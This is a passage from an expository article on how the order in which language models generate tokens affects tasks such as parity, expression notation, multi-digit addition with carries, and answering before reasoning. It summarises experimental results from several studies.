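For parity, as(T)/n equals 1. The average squared change would also be 1 if the altered network output 0, halfway between the two answers, for every string. Even a tiny change to the parameters can therefore destroy the solution on long inputs. Training makes many small changes to the parameters, so a solution surrounded by useless settings is hard to reach. For majority, as(T)/n approaches zero as the strings get longer, so the theorem predicts no such fragility.

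The experiments fit this account. Hahn and Rofin report that Chiang and Cholak could not find their own solution by ordinary training. According to *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022), transformers trained on parity also do poorly on strings with a different number of 1s from the training strings. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a memory, learn parity easily and apply it correctly to longer strings.

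Hahn and Rofin show that the brittleness disappears when the transformer can use a scratchpad. For the string 1 0 1 1, it can write the running parity after each bit, which gives 1 1 0 1, whose last bit is the answer. Each step is sensitive to at most two bits, the previous parity and the current bit of the string. A postfix parity tree provides the same kind of scratchpad, since the model writes the labels of small subtrees before those of the larger subtrees that contain them. In prefix, the model has to label the larger subtrees first, so it can't use the smaller ones' labels to do it.

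The theory explains why prefix is the harder notation in Escriva's test, but it doesn't predict the size of the gap, because the theorems concern strings of growing length. A network can memorize the parities of short lists, and how far a large pretrained model gets without writing steps depends on its training.

### Equations for word problems

An earlier comparison of notations had a different result. Griffith and Kalita (2019), in *Solving Arithmetic Word Problems Automatically Using Transformer and Unambiguous Representations*, trained small transformers to translate school problems into expressions. In one problem, Adam buys 13 tickets at a fair for 9 dollars each and has 4 left after riding the Ferris wheel. The amount he spent on the ride is (13 − 4) × 9 in infix, × − 13 4 9 in prefix and 13 4 − 9 × in postfix.

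Griffith and Kalita converted infix equations to trees, used the trees to write the same equations in prefix and postfix, and trained separate models on each notation. The models had one, two or four layers. Half were pretrained on film reviews, which did not help on average. The table gives the accuracy of the two-layer models without pretraining, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset | Problems | Prefix | Postfix | Infix |
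|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI2 (addition and subtraction) | 395 | 71.9% | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| Common Core (two steps) | 600 | 94.4% | 94.4% | 76.7% |
| Illinois (one step) | 562 | 94.1% | 94.1% | 66.7% |
| MAWPS (mixed) | 2,373 | 84.7% | 83.1% | 61.5% |
| Average | | 86.3% | 87.2% | 70.5% |

Prefix and postfix practically tied, averaging 85.4% and 85.0% over all sizes and both kinds of training, while infix averaged 69.0%. Prefix's small lead comes from one configuration in which the postfix model scored unusually low, at 80.8%. Postfix was ahead in four of the six configurations, and the best single model used it.

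Prefix is not at a disadvantage here because the operators do not depend on the values of their operands. To write the × in × − 13 4 9, the model has to recognize that the question asks for a total cost, given a price per ticket. It does not need to compute 13 − 4, and the line would still start with × if Adam had bought 14 tickets. The models could not have used the values anyway, because Griffith and Kalita replaced the numbers in each problem with tags and put them back afterwards. In a parity tree, by contrast, adding 1 to any number changes the label of the root.

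Postfix also needs some planning here. In one problem, 16 friends are playing a game, 7 quit, and each remaining player has 8 lives. The task is to find the total number of lives. A postfix model correctly wrote 8 16 7 − ×. The problem mentions the 8 last, but the model wrote it first, so it had to anticipate the multiplication at the end of the line. In both prefix and postfix, the model must settle part of the tree's shape early. This is not very demanding with at most three operators per problem, and later solvers avoid the choice between notations by building the equation directly as a tree.

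Griffith and Kalita suspect that infix did badly because the model must place and balance brackets correctly. Infix did as well as postfix on the AI2 problems, which fits this explanation because sums and differences often need no brackets. But infix was 27 points behind on the Illinois problems, which need only one operation and therefore no brackets. Either the infix equations in that dataset contained unnecessary brackets, or something else about them made them harder to learn.

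The AI2 comparison is also based on few problems. The test sets held 5% of each dataset, or about 20 AI2 problems per run. Over three runs, the difference between 71.9% and 77.2% is about three answers. The follow-up, *Solving Arithmetic Word Problems with Transformers and Preprocessing of Problem Text* (Griffith and Kalita, 2021), raised the two-layer postfix model's average from 87.2% to 94.0% by leaving numbers untagged when they seemed irrelevant to the question. That gain is much larger than any consistent difference between prefix and postfix.

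Some of the remaining errors may come from incorrect expected answers. Griffith and Kalita give an example of a failed translation in which a barn held 73 bales of hay and now holds 96. The model produced 96 73 −, which correctly gives the 23 bales added, but the paper's expected answer is 73 96 +.

### Trees told in prose

English can also express a tree, and the writer chooses the order of the parts. *The Communication Bottleneck* (Suau, Ferrando and colleagues at Apple, 2026) tests how well language models preserve an expression when they turn it into a story. A program first generates an expression with two to eight operators. One model, the writer, turns it into a word problem of two or three sentences, without mathematical symbols. Another model, the reader, is given only the word problem and the variable names, and has to recover the expression. Algebra software then checks whether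 the two expressions are equivalent, so B + A counts as correct for A + B.

For example, one model had to write a story for (E − H) − H. In its story, a farmer with E acres plants H acres of corn and another H acres of soybeans, and the question is how many acres are left. The reader answered E − (H + H), which is equivalent.

To make the expressions, the program listed the possible tree shapes for a given number of operators and a given depth, from two to six levels of operators. It then filled in the operators at random and put a variable or a whole number from 1 to 10 at each leaf. This produced 2,450 expressions. Sixteen models each wrote a story for every expression and read all sixteen models' stories, giving 256 writer-reader pairs. A filter rejected stories that contained symbols such as a plus sign next to a variable, and a rejected story counted as a failure for every reader.

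The best pairing, with GPT-5 as the writer and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the reader, recovered 92.9% of the expressions. The twelve smaller models with public weights averaged only 9.4% when paired with each other. Writing and reading were rather different skills. When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote and Gemma 3 27B read, they recovered 64.8% of the expressions, but only 4.4% when they switched roles. A model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had a rank correlation of 0.98 with its reading score and 0.47 with its writing score.

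Two of the sixteen models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, were masked diffusion models, but their flexible generation order gave them no visible advantage. Averaged over all readers, stories by LLaDA-8B led to the right expression 15.9% of the time and stories by Dream-7B 2.2%, compared with 19.0% for the autoregressive Qwen3-8B. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not rule out an effect of generation order.

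### Left-branching and right-branching trees

Suau and colleagues also asked which trees are hardest to tell. These two have the same number of operators and the same depth:

```
((A + B) × C) − D          A − (B × (C + D))

       −                       −
      / \                     / \
     ×   D                   A   ×
    / \                         / \
   +   C                       B   +
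  / \                             / \
 A   B                           C   D
```

Their measure ℓ(T) is the number of operators in the tree T whose right child is also an operator. In the left-branching tree, every right child is a variable, so ℓ is 0. In the right-branching tree, the right child of − is × and the right child of × is +, so ℓ is 2.

A story can present the left-branching tree as a series of changes to a running total, starting with A, adding B, multiplying by C and subtracting D. In a story that presents the right-branching tree in the same direction, the total starts at A, but the next step is to subtract a quantity that is only calculated later in the story. Postfix has a milder form of the same problem. Someone evaluating the left-branching tree, A B + C × D −, never has to hold more than two values at once. With the right-branching tree, A B C D + × −, they have to hold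 all four values before the first operation.

Among trees of the same depth, the average rank correlation between accuracy and ℓ(T), the number of operators that are right children, was −0.48, so accuracy tended to be lower for expressions with more of these operators. Part of this is probably because trees with more operators are harder anyway and tend to have a higher ℓ. Every operator except the root is either a left or a right child, so ℓ averages (k − 1)/2 over a set of trees with k operators and their mirror images.

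When Suau and colleagues held both depth and the number of operators fixed, and used a different measure of how far a tree leans to the right, the correlation with accuracy was −0.148, which is unlikely to be chance but is much weaker. With two operators, accuracy was 60.8% for the left-branching shape and 59.7% for the right-branching shape. Shape can matter more in larger trees. Among seven shapes with four operators and four levels, accuracy ranged from 30.6% to 52.7%.

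Division was the hardest of the four operators for the twelve smaller models, followed by subtraction. Swapping the operands changes the result in both, so the story has to make clear which quantity comes first. In one failure, GPT-5 correctly wrote that 9 is taken away from 1, but the reader, Qwen3-14B, turned this into 9 − 1.

A good writer can avoid much of the difficulty with right-branching trees. GPT-5 had to write a story for C − F × (F − (7 + F + D)), in which three operators are right children, and it chose a basketball game. The story starts with the 7 points in the innermost bracket, adds F and D, subtracts the total from F, multiplies by F, and subtracts the result from C. GPT-5 worked from the bottom of the tree up and reversed the usual order of operands where that helped. Postfix cannot reverse them, because it always writes the left operand first.

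### Where the structure gets lost

A wrong final expression may come from a misleading story or from a reader's mistake. Suau and colleagues attributed a failure to the writer if none of the sixteen readers recovered the original expression from the story, and to the reader otherwise. By this rule, the writer was responsible for 73.6% of the failures. The share was higher with smaller groups of readers, up to 91.1%, because fewer models had a chance to succeed, so the researchers report 73.6% as a minimum. The rule could still attribute a failure to the writer when the story was correct but too hard for every reader. They estimate that this almost never happened, but their estimate assumes that the readers fail independently.

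The share of failures due to the readers differed widely between writers. It was 1.3% when Gemma 3 4B wrote and 96.9% when GPT-5 did. Most stories by the weaker models do not contain the expression in a form that any reader can recover, whereas most stories by GPT-5 do, and the failures on those come mainly from weaker readers. The most common error, about 72% of all cases, was an expression with the wrong number of operators.

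To measure how much prose itself lowers accuracy, Suau and colleagues replaced the writer with a program that converts each expression without loss into either of two formats. One was the S-expression, a prefix notation with brackets, in which (A + B) × C becomes (* (+ A B) C). The other was JSON, a common data format, also with the operator before its operands. The two largest Qwen3 models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, recovered 85% to 88% of the expressions from the better of these formats. Their recovery rate was 18 to 20 percentage points lower with stories from the best writer, and the gap grew with the number of operators.

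JSON and S-expressions both put the root first, the same order that made parity trees hard to write. The order isn't a problem here because the model reads the whole line before it writes anything. Qwen3-8B recovered 75.9% of the expressions from JSON but only 37.5% from S-expressions, probably because it had seen much more JSON in training. At 32 billion parameters, accuracy was nearly the same for both formats.

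### Training models to tell trees

Training can reduce the losses in prose. Suau and colleagues trained ten of the smaller models on about 3,600 examples of writing and reading, using the same four operators and kinds of tree as the test but different letters and numbers. Before training, the models' average success as writers ranged from 0.1% to 26.9%. Afterwards, it ranged from 51.9%, for the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters), to 59.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best writer without this training, scored 45.1% with the ten untrained models as readers.

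That comparison may overstate how well the trained models write. After training, the ten models averaged 56.8% both as writers and as readers. The two averages must be equal if the trained models read one another's stories. In that case, some of the improvement comes from better readers, which Gemini's stories did not have. The training clearly helped the pairs of models, but it is less clear that each small model now writes better than Gemini.

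Suau and colleagues also tried training examples from another domain, in which the operators are steps such as gluing, polishing or stacking coloured objects. These examples raised the writing scores of nine of the ten models, while the smallest stayed at 0.1%. The best model, Phi-4, rose from 26.9% to 32.7%. The gains were smaller than those from arithmetic examples, which suggests that much of the benefit of arithmetic training comes from practice with the same operators and shapes.

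The training texts about assembly list their steps from the bottom of the tree to the top and name each result, for example "the first component". After training on them, Phi-4 described G × (D + C) / H in the same way. Its text adds D and C to get a first component, multiplies G by that to get a second, and divides the second by H. This is a poor story, but each step comes after the steps it depends on, and the names show the grouping that brackets show in infix notation.

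A model could also write such a list in a chain of thought and then turn it into a more natural story. Suau and colleagues switched thinking off for all models to measure the writing separately from any reasoning before it. They also used a single untuned prompt, and describe the scores as a lower bound. Like Escriva's results for Opus without thinking, their scores show how models perform when the answer itself has to contain all the intermediate steps.

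## Adding long numbers, and how far ahead models compute

People can write the same expression in several notations and pick the one that suits the task, but they have less choice with numbers, which start with the digit of highest place value. The addition method taught at school starts from the last digit, because each column may produce a carry into the column on its left. A left-to-right model has to write the first digit of a sum before the digits that a person would work out first.

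### A carry from the last column

Here is 147 + 255, with each carry above the column it goes to:

```
  1 1
  1 4 7
+ 2 5 5
-------
  4 0 2
```

In 147 + 255, the ones sum to 12, which gives the digit 2 and a carry of 1. The tens sum to 9, and the carry raises this to 10, which gives the digit 0 and another carry. The hundreds sum to 3, and the carry makes the first digit 4. If the second number were 252, the ones would sum to 9, nothing would carry, and the answer would be 399. The first digit the model writes therefore depends on the last digits of both numbers.

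This happens only because the tens sum to 9. A column whose two digits sum to 8 or less never sends on a carry, and one whose digits sum to 10 or more always does. Let t_j be the sum of the two digits in column j, without any carry. Column i receives a carry exactly when

t_j ≥ 10 for some column j to its right, and t_m = 9 for every column m between j and i.

A network can check this condition for all columns in parallel. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) counts basic arithmetic among the tasks that current architectures can solve exactly. So the difficulty lies in what models learn, whereas factoring may have no good method to learn. Long chains of carries are also rare. Two random digits sum to 9 one time in ten, so a model that uses only the next column cannot determine about one digit in ten. Using the next two columns reduces this to about one in a hundred.

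### One digit of lookahead

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that language models look only one column ahead when adding. On this hypothesis, a model writing the first digit of 147 + 255 uses the 4 and 5 in the tens column but not the 7 and 5 in the ones column. The tens digits add up to 9, and the model can't tell whether a carry from the ones column will make that 10, so it picks 3 or 4 at random. They tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B write one digit per token, while Llama-3-8B usually writes three.

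One test used linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a model's internal state. Baeumel and colleagues trained them on 4,500 sums to read each digit of the answer just before the model wrote the first digit. On 500 new sums, the probes for the ones digit were right less than 24% of the time in Mistral and Gemma, compared with 10% for guessing. The probes for the tens digit did notably better. In Llama-3, probes could read all three digits, because this model writes a three-digit answer as a single token and must have the whole answer ready at once.

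Another test grouped sums by what happens in the tens column. The table shows how often each model wrote the correct first digit, with 100 sums per row.

| Case | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry, tens do not sum to 9 | 231 + 124 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Carry from the ones stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| Tens sum to 10 or more | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
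| Tens sum to 9, carry from the ones | 246 + 155 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| Tens sum to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

The models made nearly all their mistakes in the last two rows, as the hypothesis predicts. But the same rows show that they make some use of the ones column. The two cases differ only in whether the ones produce a carry, so a model that ignored the ones would write the higher digit equally often in both, and its two accuracies would add up to about 100%. They add up to 148% for Mistral, 143% for Gemma-2-2B and 174% for Gemma-2-9B, far more than chance could explain. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2-9B tends to write the higher digit when it is unsure. That would explain its 94% accuracy in the first of these rows, but it would also make the model fail on most sums in the last row, where it got 80% right.

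Overall accuracy also suggests some further lookahead in the largest Gemma model. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model with one digit of lookahead would write 97.4% of first digits correctly. Of the 19 possible sums of two digits, from 0 to 18, only 9 leaves the carry open, and a guess is right half the time:

(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 = 0.974.

This counts all 19 sums as equally likely. With random digits, 9 is the most common sum, and the figure is 95%. Gemma-2-9B got 98.8% of first digits right with no worked example in the prompt, which is higher than both figures. Mistral (94.0%) and Gemma-2-2B (92.2%) were below both.

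The probes may have missed this extra information because they tested for the ones digit itself. The ones affect the first digit only by producing a carry or not, and a model could represent that without representing the ones digit. Probes can also detect information that the model never uses.

To test whether Gemma-2-9B uses what it computes about the next column, Baeumel and colleagues identified neurons involved in computing the tens digit. On sums without a carry, such as 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activity of these neurons with their activity on a sum whose tens produce a carry, such as 347 + 482. Averaged over 200 samples, the probability of the original first digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the next higher digit rose by 48.8 points. This is good evidence that the model uses these neurons to detect a carry from the next column, but it does not rule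 out a weaker influence from the column after that.

Llama-3 needs lookahead too when the answer takes more than one token. In a six-digit answer, the last digit of the first token depends on a carry from the second token. Baeumel and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter model often got this digit wrong when the carry came from two columns away. The 70-billion-parameter model got it right 79% of the time when there was no carry, 67% when the carry came from the next column, and 48% when it came from further away. The drop from 67% to 48% fits the hypothesis, but the drop from 79% to 67% does not, because one digit of lookahead is enough for a carry from the next column. The larger model also got each of the six digits wrong between 21% and 30% of the time in sums without any carries, so some of its errors had another cause.

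### Sums of several numbers

With more than two numbers, looking ahead one column leaves the carry uncertain in more cases, because a column can receive a carry larger than 1. Baeumel and colleagues give the example 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, which is 901. The tens digits sum to 28. With four numbers, the ones can carry anything from 0 to 3, so the tens could total 28 to 31, and the carry to the hundreds could be 2 or 3. The ones sum to 21, so the tens total 30 and the carry to the hundreds is 3. A model that ignored the ones would have to guess between 8 and 9 for the first digit.

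For four numbers, the carry is uncertain when the column's sum ends in 7, 8 or 9, as 9 of the 37 possible sums do. If all 37 sums are equally likely, the predicted accuracy on the first digit is 87.8%. With random digits, the carry is uncertain 30% of the time, which lowers the prediction to 85%. For ten numbers, Baeumel and colleagues predict 55.5%.

Measured accuracy fell much faster. In the first version of their paper, Baeumel and colleagues report that Llama-3-8B got the whole answer right 99.2% of the time when adding two numbers, 59.5% with four and 0.9% with eleven. Limited lookahead cannot explain all of this. The last digit of a sum doesn't depend on any carry, yet Mistral's accuracy on it fell from 95.4% with two numbers to 64.0% with four and 10.6% with eleven, about what guessing would give. Some of these errors may follow from wrong digits earlier in the answer. But it seems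 small models also have trouble adding many digits at once, and Baeumel and colleagues suspect the models saw few such sums in training.

### Writing the answer backwards

Carries move from right to left, so a model could write the answer in that order too. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained models with 10.6 million parameters from scratch on sums of up to three digits. They trained some models on sums in the usual form, such as 128+367=495, and others on sums with the answer reversed, such as 128+367=594.

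In the reversed form, the model can work out each carry from the digits already on the page. For 147 + 255, it first adds 7 and 5 to get 12, and writes 2. It then adds 4, 5 and the carried 1 to get 10, and writes 0. For the last digit, it has to work out whether the tens column produced a carry. Since 4 + 5 is 9 but the digit on the page is 0, a carry must have come in and another must have gone out. Each step depends on only two columns, however long the numbers are.

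With 10,000 training examples, the models that wrote answers in the usual order stalled at just over 85% accuracy. Those that wrote them in reverse jumped to nearly 100% somewhere between 1,000 and 4,000 examples. Some of this gain may come from formatting rather than order. Lee and colleagues put a dollar sign before and after each reversed example but not around the ordinary ones, and they mention that padding, which the dollar signs replaced, had helped in both orders.

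Lee and colleagues also trained models to write out the columns with their carries before giving the answer in the usual order. These models needed even fewer examples, but they had to write more text. This format is the better choice for a model that has already been pretrained on ordinary numbers. Lee and colleagues found that fine-tuning such models on reversed numbers could make them less accurate, because the new format conflicted with what they had learned. The models did not learn a general method of addition from either format. When the training data left out numbers of one length, the models did badly on that length.

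### Grouping digits from the right

Models whose tokens hold several digits have a further problem, because the boundaries between tokens may fall in different places in the question and the answer. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, give this example, where bars mark the boundaries:

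| | Grouped from the left | Grouped from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830\|208\|0 | 8\|302\|080 |
| Second number | 352\|945\|6 | 3\|529\|456 |
| Sum | 118\|315\|36 | 11\|831\|536 |

The answer has one more digit than the numbers above it, so when the groups start from the left, its groups don't cover the same columns as theirs. The group 315 in the answer covers columns from two groups in each number. When the groups start from the right, they always cover the same columns.

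Singh and Strouse forced the models to group digits from the right by writing the numbers with commas, as in 8,302,080. They tested 90 sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight worked examples in each prompt. Accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators, such as #, worked about as well as commas. Neither extra spaces nor separators that kept the grouping from the left helped, so the gain did not come from the additional tokens.

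When digits were grouped from the left, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% of answers right if the answer was longer than both numbers. In all the other such sums, except for 0.5% with no valid answer of the right length, it got the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. The number of carries made no clear difference. The comma therefore fixes how the digits line up, but the model still writes the answer from left to right.

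A smaller share of the errors does seem to come from carries. When digits were grouped from the right, GPT-3.5 made 25 mistakes in 1,300 sums, and 24 of them were off by one, nearly always in the last digit of a token, which depends on a carry from the next token. The model has to work out all the digits within a token together, and it rarely missed a carry between them.

Singh and Strouse also had GPT-3.5 repeat each problem with commas before answering it. This worked nearly as well as putting the commas in the question when the prompt contained enough examples.

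### Searching for an order

People got the idea of reversing the digits from how they do addition themselves. In *Chain of Thought in Order*, Sato, Kawamoto and Kera (2026) search for a good order automatically. They train one small model on the same problems with the answers in many different orders, up to about 10,000 at once. After one or two passes through the data, they measure the loss for each order. They can identify easy orders this early because the loss on those orders falls fastest. The search first rearranges large blocks of the answer, then the tokens within the blocks, and repeats the short training run for each new set of candidates.

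The longest answers for which the search succeeded without a helpful starting point came from a task with a running total that never drops below zero. If x_1, x_2 and so on are the numbers in the prompt, the answer starts with y_1 = x_1 and continues with

y_i = max(x_i + y_{i−1}, 0).

When the model works from left to right, it can compute each y from just one number in the prompt and the previous y. In another order, it may have to redo several steps internally, because negative totals are replaced with zero and their original values are lost. An answer with 13 tokens has about 6 billion possible orders. The search found the left-to-right order, and a larger model trained on it got 99.2% of answers right, compared with 1.9% for one trained on the reverse order.

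For multiplication, the search found that the last digit should come first, as Shen and colleagues had reported in 2023. This order helps because multiplication involves large carries, and because the model has to keep partial products until it can add them up, as the University of Chicago notes in its account of a study by Xiaoyan Bai, Chenhao Tan and others. Sato and colleagues reported the following success rates.

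| Digits in the product | Usual order | Order found by the search | Was it the reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72.9% | 100% | yes |
| 12 | 51.4% | 51.4% | no |
| 20 | 9.7% | 98.2% | yes |

The 10-digit search began with orders picked at random from about 3.6 million possibilities. It took just over three hours, less than half as long as the final training. The 20-digit search began with partly sorted orders. The method also tests each candidate together with its mirror image, which makes a full reversal easier to find than an equally good but irregular order. The failure at 12 digits shows how much the search depends on its starting point. Sato and colleagues explain that when even the best order is hard to learn, its loss does not fall visibly faster than that of other orders early in training.

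### The order in which models learn the digits

An order that makes a sum easy to compute does not always make it easy to learn. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained models the same size as Lee and colleagues' on a million sums of four numbers, such as 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. The models learned the digits in order from the thousands to the ones, even when the answer was written in reverse, with the ones first. Models that wrote answers in the usual order also learned faster overall, the opposite of what Lee and colleagues had found with two numbers.

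Zhao and colleagues explain this with mutual information, written I(a; e), which measures how much knowing a helps predict e. If a is the hundreds digit of one of the four numbers and e is the thousands digit of the answer, I(a; e) is positive, because large numbers have large sums. It is zero if e is any lower digit of the answer. Knowing that one number ends in 9 does not help predict the last digit of the sum when the other three last digits are unknown.

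The lower digits become easier to predict once the model has learned something about the carries. If the tens column produces a carry of 3, for example, its total is between 30 and 39, so a larger tens digit in one of the numbers makes a larger tens digit in the answer more likely. In the notation of Zhao and colleagues, I(a; e | c) is positive when a and e are digits in the same column and c is the carry that leaves it. The model can therefore use what it has learned about higher digits to start learning lower ones.

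They tested this by replacing the thousands digit in the training answers with a random digit from 0 to 3. The models then failed to learn any of the lower digits, even though these were still correct. They also failed to learn the lower digits of reversed answers when the thousands digit was correct but training ignored mistakes in it. This is surprising, because the ones digit comes first in a reversed answer and depends only on the last digits of the four numbers being added.

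Like parity, the ones digit of a sum changes whenever any one of its inputs does, which makes it hard for transformers to learn. A model can memorize the 100 pairs of last digits that are possible with two numbers, but four numbers have 10,000 combinations. This may be why reversal helped Lee and colleagues but not Zhao and colleagues. The studies also chose their training examples differently, since Lee and colleagues balanced theirs by the number of digits and carries.

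Larger models with up to 100 million parameters learned the digits in the same order, as did a pretrained model with a billion parameters. When trained to multiply a long number by a single digit, the models learned the digits from both ends towards the middle. So a good generation order can shorten the computation needed for each token, but the model still needs training data from which it can learn that computation.

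### Planning a rhyme

One reply to all these concerns is that a left-to-right model can compute a later token internally before it writes the earlier ones. Anthropic researchers reported an example in 2025, after tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. The first line, about a man who sees a carrot, ends in "grab it". Claude's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

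TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* (2025) reports that Claude represented words that rhyme with "grab it" at the break between the lines. It had "rabbit" available six words before writing it. Anthropic's researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. When they suppressed the representation of "rabbit" at the line break, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Claude was therefore using the planned word to write the rest of the line.

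Six words is much further ahead than one digit, but the model can find "rabbit" from the first line without working out the words in between. To write the first digit of a sum, the model may have to take account of every column. The distance to a later token therefore matters less than how much computation it takes to determine that token.

Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for this kind of planning. The model must represent a later word and go on to write it because of that representation, and the representation must also affect the words that come before it. The Qwen3 models they studied, which have up to 14 billion parameters, often represented a rhyme ahead of time, but even the larger models seldom used it to prepare the words leading up to it. Therefore, a probe that can read a future word from a model's internal state doesn't by itself show that the model is planning.

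Anthropic also traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the size of the answer, while another works out its last digit. ht0324's review of the research, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compares the second path to a lookup table, in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 give an answer ending in 5. Together the paths give 95. When asked how it found the answer, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1, so a model's own account is poor evidence of how it adds.

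Here too, the model computes the last digit before writing anything. But with numbers this short, an estimate and the last digit are enough to determine the two-digit answer, and they would not be enough for the middle digits of a long one. Tracing can show that a path exists, but it can't rule out others, because it captures only part of what happens in the model, even for short prompts.

*Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) examines how LLaMA 3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, handles arithmetic expressions with three numbers and two operators, with brackets in different places. The results of the first operation appeared in the model's internal state before it wrote the answer, and probes could read from an operator's representation whether it takes precedence. This is evidence that the model works out part of the tree internally. But the prompt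 contained the whole expression, including the brackets, so the experiment did not test the harder problem a model faces when it has to find the expression on its own.

### Long addition with and without tools

Bie and colleagues tested how well larger models add long numbers. For every length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 pairs of random numbers and asked each model to write just the sum. The models included Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Every model without tools fell well below 100% accuracy as the numbers grew, and most already made some mistakes at 20 digits. The instruction to write just the sum discourages visible working. Some of these models can reason in hidden tokens before they answer, but Bie and colleagues did not compare results with and without it.

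Many mistakes were what Bie and colleagues call close carry errors. In these, a column's total, including any incoming carry, is 9 and the model writes the next digit to the left 1 too high, or the total is 10 and the model writes that digit 1 too low. Writing 3 as the first digit of 147 + 255 is an example. Only about half of the columns with these totals require more than one digit of lookahead. For instance, 5 + 5 with no incoming carry totals 10, but it produces a carry whatever the columns to its right contain. So the larger models' errors resemble those that Baeumel and colleagues found but don't exactly match their hypothesis.

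About one column in five has a total of 9 or 10. If a model gets each of these wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and makes no other mistakes, its chance of getting a sum with n of them right is

(1 − p)^n.

With p at 2%, a 75-digit sum with 15 such columns would be correct 74% of the time. Bie and colleagues found that this formula often predicted quite well where the first close carry error would occur, although several models were more accurate near the end of the number.

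The other common mistake was to shift one of the numbers by a few places before adding. Together, the two kinds made up 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Most of Claude's errors were close carries. Most of GPT-5's and Gemini's were shifts, so those two models had more trouble keeping the digits lined up than anticipating a carry. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, because it still groups digits in threes from the left, and other lengths leave a shorter group at the end.

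Long addition can also be made reliable without better lookahead. A model can work through the columns from right to left in a chain of thought, then copy the digits into the answer in the usual order. A masked diffusion model could fill in the last digit first. The simplest solution is to let the model run a program. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could execute code, it usually added the numbers with a short Python script, and it was the only system in the test whose accuracy did not drop significantly as the numbers got longer. It made its few errors when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result.

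## Answers written before their reasoning

When a language model writes a sum from left to right, it writes a digit before reaching the columns that determine it. Similarly, a prompt that asks for the conclusion first makes the model write its whole answer before its reasoning. Such prompts are common. Many business reports state the conclusion before the arguments, and developers who request JSON output often list the answer field before the explanation field.

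### One problem in two orders

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, use a problem from GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems. Eliza earns 10 dollars an hour for the first 40 hours of the week and 1.2 times as much for overtime. How much does she earn in a week of 45 hours? A model could answer in either of these forms:

```
{"reasoning": "45 − 40 = 5 hours of overtime, at 1.2 × 10 = 12.
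               40 × 10 = 400, 5 × 12 = 60, 400 + 60 = 460.",
 "answer": 460}

{"answer": 460,
 "reasoning": "45 − 40 = 5 hours of overtime, at 1.2 × 10 = 12.
               40 × 10 = 400, 5 × 12 = 60, 400 + 60 = 460."}
```

In the first form, each result takes one operation on numbers already written, and the answer repeats the last result. In the second, the model has to do all five operations internally before it writes 460.

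If the model overlooks the overtime rate and writes 450, the reasoning that follows can reach 460 and contradict the answer, or it can also leave out the overtime rate and justify 450. A program that reads the answer field gets 450 in both cases.

Let q be the question, r the reasoning and a the answer. A model that reasons first gives an answer the total probability

p(a | q) = Σ p(r | q) · p(a | r, q), with r running over all possible reasoning.

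A model that answers first must compute p(a | q), the probability of an answer a given the question q, before it has written any reasoning r. It has only its fixed number of layers to do this, a limit that Feng and colleagues studied for arithmetic expressions.

A model's explanation can influence its answer only if the explanation comes first, though the request for an explanation can influence the answer in either order because it is in the prompt. *GPTNT*, a 2026 benchmark in which pairs of models defuse a simulated bomb, therefore requires every model to write its thoughts before its action. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), three models answered survey questions about affordable housing. When they explained themselves before choosing, their choices matched the ones they made without any explanation only 65% to 79% of the time. All three matched more often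 when they explained themselves afterwards. These questions have no correct answer, so the experiment shows that the order affects the answers but can't show whether explaining first improves them.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 with thinking off. In the test question, a user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Given a ten-line prompt with instructions to work through the situation, the task, the action and the result, Claude gave the correct answer, "drive", in all 100 trials. Jo then put the same four steps into the 60-line prompt of an interview-coaching product, which also included an instruction to lead with specifics. With this prompt, Claude was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

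One response began "Short answer: Walk." and then worked out that the car had to be at the car wash. With the second profile, five responses recognized this and still failed to recommend driving. But the long prompt differed from the short one in many other ways, so the answer's position may explain only part of the drop.

### Three models told to answer first

Yu and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on Qwen2.5-7B, which is autoregressive, and two masked diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. LLaDA was trained from scratch, while Dream's training started from the weights of an autoregressive model. The researchers instructed the models in one prompt to give the reasoning and then the answer, and in the other to begin the response with "Answer:" and the number.

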